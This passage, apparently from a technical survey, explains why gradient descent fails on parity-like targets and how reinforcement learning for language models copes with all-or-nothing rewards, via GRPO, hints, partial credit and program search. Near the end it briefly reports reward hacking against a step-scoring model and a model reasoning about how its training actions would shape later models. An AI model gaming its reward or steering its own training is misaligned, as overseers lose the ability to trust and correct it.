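If the learner knows that the subset is small, there are fewer possibilities. The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applies to any collection of uncorrelated targets, so it gives these values for 50 bits and G = 1:

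| Subset size k | Possible subsets | Typical variation of the gradient, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 126 trillion | 0.00000009 |

Ordinary networks can learn the parity of k bits out of n when k is small. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, describes 2022 experiments by Boaz Barak and colleagues in which standard architectures learned such parities in close to the statistical-query limit on the number of steps, which is roughly n raised to a power proportional to k.

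The loss in these experiments stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. During that time, the networks were slowly amplifying a small difference between the slopes for the relevant and irrelevant bits. A network can therefore be learning while its loss is flat, but the flat curve doesn't show how much longer training will take.

### When each part makes the next visible

The number of relevant bits isn't the only thing that matters. Compare two targets that both depend on three bits:

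- b₁b₂b₃
- b₁ + b₁b₂ + b₁b₂b₃

The second is much easier, because learning b₁ creates a slope toward b₂, and learning b₂ creates one toward b₃.

Suppose a single hidden unit computes t + ½t², where t = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂, and both weights start at zero. For the easier target, the slope of the squared loss is −1 for w₁, because b₁ is correlated with the target, and 0 for w₂, because b₂ alone is not. Once w₁ has moved away from zero, the unit's response to b₂ depends on b₁, so the slope for w₂ becomes −w₁, reflecting the correlation between b₁b₂ and the target. When the target is b₁b₂b₃ alone, both slopes are zero at the start, so neither weight moves.

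In 2023, Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz introduced leap complexity to measure this. They write the target as a sum of products of bits and order the products to introduce new bits as gradually as possible. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product introduces. It is 1 for b₁ + b₁b₂ + b₁b₂b₃, 2 for b₁ + b₁b₂b₃ and 3 for b₁b₂b₃. They conjectured that training time grows roughly as n to the power of the leap, or as n² if the leap is 1. With n = 50 bits, that is 2,500 for a leap of 1 and about 10¹⁷ for a leap of 10, ignoring constants.

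Training on such targets tends to pass close to a series of saddle points, and the loss drops each time the network learns a new group of bits. A parity of k bits has no simpler part to learn first, so it has a leap of k, the largest possible for a function of k bits.

### Hard to learn without bad minima

Gradient descent can fail to learn a target even when the loss surface isn't full of bad local minima, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. They studied tree tensor networks, a generalisation of linear networks. Each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it using a function that is linear in each input separately, as xy is linear in x and in y, so the whole network can compute nonlinear functions.

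A tree tensor network can compute any logical formula that uses each input bit once. To compute the parity of all n bits, the lowest nodes each compute the parity of two input bits, and each node above them combines two results from the level below, up to the root. With 16 bits, this takes 15 nodes with eight weights each. A node can also ignore an input, so these networks can compute the parity of any subset. Kearns's theorem therefore applies, and a polynomial number of full-batch gradient descent steps isn't enough to learn every function these networks can compute.

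Nevertheless, if the network can represent the target exactly, every "minimum-norm" local minimum is global. A point is minimum-norm if no other weights produce the same outputs with a smaller sum of squares. This condition is fairly natural for training, because a run with infinitely small steps that starts at a minimum-norm point passes only through such points, and weight decay brings other runs toward them exponentially fast.

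Without the condition, bad local minima can exist, and Furman and colleagues construct one. But even then, every imperfect point has a path to lower loss that never goes uphill. The theorem also requires the squared loss, a target the network can represent, and a tree structure, which has no loops. Furman and colleagues give or cite counterexamples showing that the result can fail when any one of these is dropped.

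The difficulty can instead come from very flat saddle points. Furman and colleagues proved that at every stationary point above the global minimum, at least one node's weight matrix has a lower rank than it could have, meaning the network uses less than its full capacity. They checked this theorem and the one about local minima in the proof-checking language Lean.

For parity, they examined the point where every weight is ½, at which the network gives "odd" and "even" equal scores for every input. This is a saddle of order at least n/2. If the weights move a small distance t away from it, the loss falls by at most a constant times

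t^(n/2 + 1)

The exponent is the number of nodes that have to change together. If one of the n/2 lowest nodes keeps its original weights, it ignores its two input bits, so the output has no correlation with the parity, just as b₁b₂ had none with b₁b₂b₃. The root has to change as well. For 16 bits, nine nodes must change, and if t is 0.1, t⁹ is one billionth. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true order is n − 2, which they confirmed numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

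Gradient descent takes far longer to leave such a saddle than a strict one, where the curvature is negative in some direction. Suppose the loss falls as s² along the best direction away from a strict saddle, and as s⁹ along the best direction here. With infinitely small steps, moving from s = 0.1 to s = 1 takes 1.15 units of time from the strict saddle and about 159,000 from this one.

These results show that tree tensor networks have no bad local minima, at least at minimum-norm points, so such minima can't explain the failure there. They don't prove that the saddle is the whole explanation. Nobody has shown that a typical run comes close to this point, and Furman and colleagues only suggest that flat saddles account for the hardness. They describe the point as "halfway" to the solution, but the network there gives every input the same answer, so it has learned nothing about parity. Shalev-Shwartz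 and colleagues had concluded that uninformative gradients, not local minima or saddles, caused the failures in their experiments. The two accounts are compatible, since the gradient around a very flat saddle is tiny and provides little information.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

A large parity can be computed from smaller ones. To find the product of eight bits, a network can multiply them in four pairs, multiply the four results in two pairs, and then multiply the last two. If the training data include every intermediate product, each step is a parity of only two values. With 50 input bits, the network then has to find the right pair among 1,225 possibilities, rather than the right set of eight among 537 million.

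Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this idea with images. Each input was a set of k small pictures of a line, and the answer was the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines. A network trained only on the final answer succeeded for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When training also included the correct slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough for every k they tried where the final parity was learnable.

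Language models can receive intermediate results as a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that this can help with parities whose size grows in proportion to n. A learner that gets only final answers and slightly inaccurate gradients still has an average squared error close to 1 after a polynomial number of examples and queries, which is no better than always outputting zero. If the training data include the intermediate products, even a one-layer Transformer can learn the task efficiently.

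Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a network can later do without the written steps. Their training method starts with all the intermediate products visible, then hides one level of the tree at a time while a further layer of the network learns to compute the hidden products. For a parity of eight bits, this takes three stages, whereas hiding one product at a time would take seven. The trained network gives the answer in a single pass. Training requires a number of examples polynomial in n.

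The proof uses a heavily simplified Transformer. Its attention depends only on positions, its other layers have fixed weights, and the training rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after each step. A more basic limitation is that whoever writes the intermediate products must already know the secret subset. The theorem doesn't contradict Kearns's, because the prepared data provides the information about the subset that gradient descent couldn't find on its own.

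Intermediate steps may also help a trained model generalise to new inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an error bound for parity that grows linearly with the input length when the model uses a chain of thought, and exponentially when it doesn't. However, they assume the learner has already found a flat solution with small weights that fits all the training data, so the bound can't explain how gradient descent would find one.

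### Revealing less and less of the solution

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, tried a similar approach on a real language model. The model reads 16 bits and replies with 16 pairs of bits. It can choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second must be the parity of the first, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. A random reply of the right length has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being entirely correct, so a model rewarded only for a fully correct reply has almost nothing to learn from.

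AdaBack gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and has it complete the rest. If only the last pair is missing, a guess is right half the time. For each training example, the method reveals less of the solution after the model does well and more after it does badly.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and 1,024 training examples. All the runs began with ordinary fine-tuning on complete solutions, which taught the model the format but not the rule. Standard reinforcement learning then got stuck at a reward of 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting. AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations. An earlier method that also revealed partial solutions, but didn't adapt to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

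AdaBack also outperformed standard reinforcement learning on three collections of mathematics problems when training started from a base model, which has had only pretraining. It did not help models that had already been trained to follow instructions, or whose pretraining had covered most of the problem types. This suggests that such models could already find enough correct solutions without help, or that neither method could extend what they had learned. Either way, the parity task exaggerates how much AdaBack helps in ordinary use.

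### Do real tasks resemble parity?

One way to compare tasks is by average sensitivity, which Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) define in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* as the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. The parity of 101 bits has an average sensitivity of 101, the maximum, while a majority vote of 101 bits has one of about 8, because a single vote matters only when the result is close.

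The average sensitivity of a one-layer Transformer provably grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the input length. Such a Transformer therefore can't compute parity on long inputs, however it is trained. Two layers can be enough, and four are enough under more realistic assumptions about the design. When a deeper Transformer fails on parity, the problem may lie in training.

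Many practical tasks have low sensitivity. Changing one pixel rarely turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a network that recognises only ears does better than chance. On such tasks, gradient descent has a useful slope to follow long before the network has a complete solution.

Arithmetic can be much closer to parity. To tell whether the sum of 50 whole numbers is odd, a model has to find the parity of their last binary digits, and knowing only 49 of the numbers doesn't help. It doesn't help with the last decimal digit of the sum either. But adding two numbers is far easier, because each digit of the answer depends mainly on two digits and a carry. People also add long lists by writing running totals, and text that includes those totals gives a language model the intermediate steps. Arithmetic is therefore most like parity when a model has to learn from final answers alone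 and reply without writing out any steps.

Some problems are slow to learn because the loss curves much more in some directions than in others, even though the gradient contains the necessary information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a linear layer to find the corners of a zigzag line from its heights at n points. The loss was convex and the layer could represent the exact solution, but the condition number, which measures how uneven the curvature is, grew at least as fast as n^3.5. For 100 points that is ten million, ignoring constants. A deeper network didn't solve the problem. A convolutional layer, which applies the same three weights at every point, reduced the growth to n³, and preconditioning then made the number of steps independent of n.

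Even when a network could learn a parity-like pattern, an easier one may prevent it from doing so. Suppose an image's background and a complicated combination of its details each predict its label perfectly. The network learns the background first, which removes its errors and, with them, the slopes it would need to learn the combination. If the background later stops matching the label, the network fails. This tendency to learn simple patterns over complicated ones, called simplicity bias, is one of the implicit biases of training.

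Paren compared the bias in Transformers and in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks, using parities of about half the input bits. Transformers were more robust to wrong labels than MLPs but did worse on longer parities. MLPs also kept improving with more data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and the two used different learning rates and regularisation.

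More data could even make the Transformers worse. A Transformer twice as wide, trained on 30 times as many examples for twice as many steps, learned parities less well than the smaller original. It was trained on each example about 21 times instead of 320. Paren found that its accuracy was low on the training data too, so it had failed to fit the examples in the steps available. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the data weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

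## What happens when the objective gives no slope to follow?

Gradient descent can't directly minimise an objective made of flat steps, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling the model's outputs at random, which makes the average reward change smoothly with the parameters. But if the model almost never succeeds, nearly every estimate of that slope is zero too. Developers then need another source of information, or a search method that doesn't use slopes.

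Whether a program passes its tests is a typical stepped objective. If a model always picks the most likely next token, a tiny change to its weights usually leaves every token the same, so the program and its score don't change. A slightly larger change might replace one token and make a failing program pass. The gradient is zero on both sides of that jump in the score, so it doesn't indicate that the jump is near.

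### From pass or fail to a slope

Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and let r(y) be 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. The average reward is

J(w) = Σ π(y)r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The rewards are still all or nothing, but the probabilities vary smoothly with w. If a small change to the weights raises the chance of a correct program from 0.3 to 0.301, the average reward rises by 0.001.

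The gradient of J is Σ r(y)∇π(y), which has far too many terms to compute. But ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), so

∇J = Σ π(y)r(y)∇log π(y) = E[r(y)∇log π(y)]

This is the policy gradient, an average over the model's own outputs, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate of it. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which backpropagation can differentiate.

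Subtracting a baseline b from every reward doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because E[∇log π(y)] = ∇Σπ(y) = ∇1 = 0. But it can make the estimate much less noisy. The difference r(y) − b is called the advantage. Each update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the simplest case, a model has one parameter w and succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The slope of log π is 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure, and the slope of the average reward is p(1 − p). The slope of the average reward is therefore 0.25 when p is 0.5, but about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001.

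### When every answer scores the same

GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods in the earlier Countdown comparison, samples a group of answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward gradient. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The same happens if all 16 are correct, but then there is little left to learn from that question.

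For a success probability p and a group of size G, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the chance of a group with no signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G. With 16 samples, that leaves these chances of a useful group:

| Success probability | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.997% |
| 0.1 | 81.5% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% |

In the last row, the model produces about 10,000 answers for each group that teaches it anything.

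Such groups are common. Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard training collection, and on 82.9% of the problems in the harder DAPO-Math. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. Many training runs also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. When every attempt in a group fails, only this penalty contributes to the gradient, and it can undo earlier learning.

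The objective also gives hard questions less weight even when they produce a signal. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each advantage by the group's average reward, which amounts to maximising log p instead of p. In the one-parameter example, as p drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the slope of p falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, while the slope of log p rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The method still gets no gradient from a group without a correct answer.

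### New abilities or sharper old ones?

A policy gradient can only raise or lower the probability of answers that the model has sampled, so it might "sharpen" the model, making its existing good answers more likely without adding new ones. Some of this sharpening is possible without training. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising each to the fourth power and rescaling gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Karan and Du, who sampled from an untrained base model in this way and came close to GRPO's results on a mathematics test.

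The usual way to tell the two apart is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts per question, the base model's expected pass@64 is 99.9%, while the trained model's is 50%.

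Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar tests on code and images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each.

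With that many attempts, a model might reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had answered. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. They also found that training on a stronger model's solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

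Researchers on NVIDIA's ProRL project reached a more optimistic conclusion by training a small model for much longer, with measures to keep its answers varied. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported lasting expansion of the model's abilities on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, and plateaus on others.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested ProRL's models question by question, with four of ProRL's eight authors taking part. Given up to thousands of attempts per question, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, a ProRL model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt and its base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs,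 ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

On three tasks, ProRL's advantage lasted up to the largest number of attempts tried, which supported its claim. So there was some expansion, but Wu and colleagues found that the losses were larger for every model they examined. The net loss was small for the models with 14 billion parameters.

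Part of the improvement on a single attempt comes simply from finishing within the limit on answer length more often. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, sampling eight answers per problem. Under a tight limit, 82% of the change in score came from how often a model finished. On problems where training helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 0.68 and their base models 0.44, but the base models scored 0.80 when allowed about 64,000.

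When the base models had enough room, the trained ones were mainly more reliable. Solving problems that the base model had missed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and could confirm only 3.5% of these successes. Eight attempts are far fewer than Wu's thousands, so this result is better evidence about everyday accuracy than about the limits of what a base model can produce.

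Reinforcement learning can also add little after a model has trained on good demonstrations. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) fine-tuned a model on 1,200 correct solutions, after which it nearly solved their benchmark. Another 60 steps of GRPO had no detectable effect on similar problems and added 0.33 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. The remaining errors were mostly the same in every sample, so many groups of samples probably gave GRPO no signal to learn from.

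### Partial credit

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from a task that a model failed in all 128 attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned a 2010 puzzle game into a programming language that no model had seen. A program had to recognise a given pattern in a string of colours. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters in three ways:

- With a pass-or-fail reward from the start, it made no progress.
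- With the fraction of test cases passed as the reward, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct.
- With the graded reward first and pass or fail afterwards, it stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

The graded reward works at first because a program that passes three tests and one that passes seven get different scores, which gives the group a signal. Progress then stalls because a program can pass many of the tests without the right idea. But the graded reward only has to make full solutions slightly more common, because each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. Even a success rate of 0.1% would give at least one full solution in about half the steps.

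This result refutes the strong claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base version can do in a realistic number of attempts. It doesn't show that a pass-or-fail reward alone is enough to do this. The puzzles were also all of one kind. In separate tests on simulating bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder and recombined problems but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

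Mathematics has no test cases to count, so Agrawal and colleagues used a second model that scores each step of a solution. They used it only when every answer in a group had failed, and otherwise relied on the ordinary check. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was about 20% higher than with plain GRPO and similar baselines for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 12% higher for one with 7 billion. The restriction matters because the second model makes mistakes. When training only maximised its scores, the scores rose but the share of correct answers stayed flat.

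### Helping the model find a first success

Another approach is to make correct answers easier to sample. A solution with probability 0.0001 takes 10,000 attempts to find on average, but if a hint raises the probability to 0.01, it takes 100. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) added a short suggestion, such as "Pythagorean theorem", to many of the attempts without checking whether it was the right one. With 8 attempts per problem, their method scored 0.489 on average over five benchmarks. Plain GRPO needed 32 attempts and about five times as many tokens to reach 0.487, and with 64 attempts its score fell to 0.451.

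Hints can contain much more than that. In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed the model the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and then trained it to write such reasoning without the hint. After ten hours, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 82.9% on chemistry questions, compared with 73.9% for GRPO. However, a version that learned in the same way from the model's own unaided successes reached 81.4%, so most of the gain over GRPO didn't come from revealing the answer.

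A stronger model can also supply a few examples. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran GRPO, and repeated the process three times. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by 9.8 percentage points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the models' new knowledge, however, came from the teacher.

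Other methods try to stop training from narrowing the range of answers. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards a set of answers according to its average score multiplied by the variety of strategies in it. A wrong answer can then get a positive advantage if it uses a different strategy. This improved pass@k by up to 20%. It doesn't help when every answer in a group fails, because the average score is zero, which makes the product zero.

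Evolution strategies, which search by randomly changing the parameters, seem to preserve variety without a special reward. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, compared them with reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. They stayed above the base model up to 128 attempts, whereas reinforcement learning eventually fell below it. The suggested reason is that evolution strategies look for parameters whose neighbours also do well, instead of directly raising the probability of particular answers. They too need some variation in reward, because if every copy in the population scores zero, the scores give no indication of how to change the parameters.

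### How much can sharpening achieve?

The distinction between sharpening and discovery depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle its base version could write any proof if sampled enough times. Training can therefore add an ability only in the sense that it brings within practical reach something that wasn't before.

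Better reliability at each step can let a model complete long tasks that it almost never completed before. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. Reinforcement learning may also teach models to combine skills they already have. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models learned individual skills from demonstrations and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning.

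Current reasoning models have gone well beyond known solutions. Hayes and colleagues point to OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, in which a model found an arrangement of points that no mathematician had discovered. So "sharpening" can't mean only repeating what people have already worked out. What reinforcement learning contributed is still unclear, because the result also relied on searching through many candidate proofs, and the published comparisons with base models cover much smaller systems. Because the search needs many candidates, training would do more harm if it narrowed the range of answers.

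### Searching over programs

Some systems improve a program without calculating any slope. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) pairs language models with automatic evaluators. It repeats three steps:

1. A language model reads earlier programs and their scores, and proposes a change.
2. The system runs the new program and scores it.
3. The program and its score go into a database that guides later proposals.

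This resembles the local search for a short tour described at the start, except that a language model, rather than a fixed list, supplies the changes to try. The score doesn't have to be smooth, and the language model's weights needn't change. A proposal can rewrite a whole algorithm at once, so a better program doesn't have to be a small change from the current one. The score must be reliable and quick to compute, however, and nothing guarantees that the search will find an improvement.

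AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, shows how wasteful such a search can be. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs found its best-known result, a record in a problem about sets of points called cap sets. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that FunSearch tried two million programs for another construction, at a cost of $800 to $1,400. That paper's own system explicitly predicted why each change should help, then examined where the prediction failed. It reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to a language model, although on a different problem.

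Simple versions can work too. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) used a single script that asked a language model for one change at a time and kept no database of programs. It broke ten circle-packing records for $28. The starting program used L-BFGS to adjust the circles' positions, so the language model was searching for better ways to use a gradient method.

People still design most of these searches, but agents have begun to run them. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent decides which earlier attempts to revisit and what to try next, while a separate program scores the results. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) used teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification,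 makes it harder for a wrong program to get a good score. AlphaEvolve has been on general sale to Google's cloud customers since July 2026. The customer provides a starting algorithm and a goal (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

Many decisions about training a model have no slope either. The number of layers is a whole number, and a collection of documents is either in the training data or not. Testing one of these choices properly can take a full training run, so people usually rely on small experiments and experience. Agents now make some of these choices, as OPAL did when it rewrote an optimiser during training.

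A language model can design the reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that rewrites both the reward function and the information an agent receives about its surroundings, then trains the agent to see how well each version works. On five simulated tasks, its agents succeeded between 45% and 99% of the time. With a plain pass-or-fail reward and unprocessed information, training failed on all but the easiest task. On the hard version of one task, agents succeeded 1% of the time when the system changed only the reward and 85% when it changed both.

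### Improving the wrong number

All these methods improve the reward that the software measures, whether or not it matches what the developers want. A reward that is easier to optimise can make the mismatch worse, as the step-scoring model did when training maximised its scores directly. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The optimiser was working correctly, since following the slope did increase the reward.

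In reinforcement learning, the model also produces its own training data. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions in training would shape later models.
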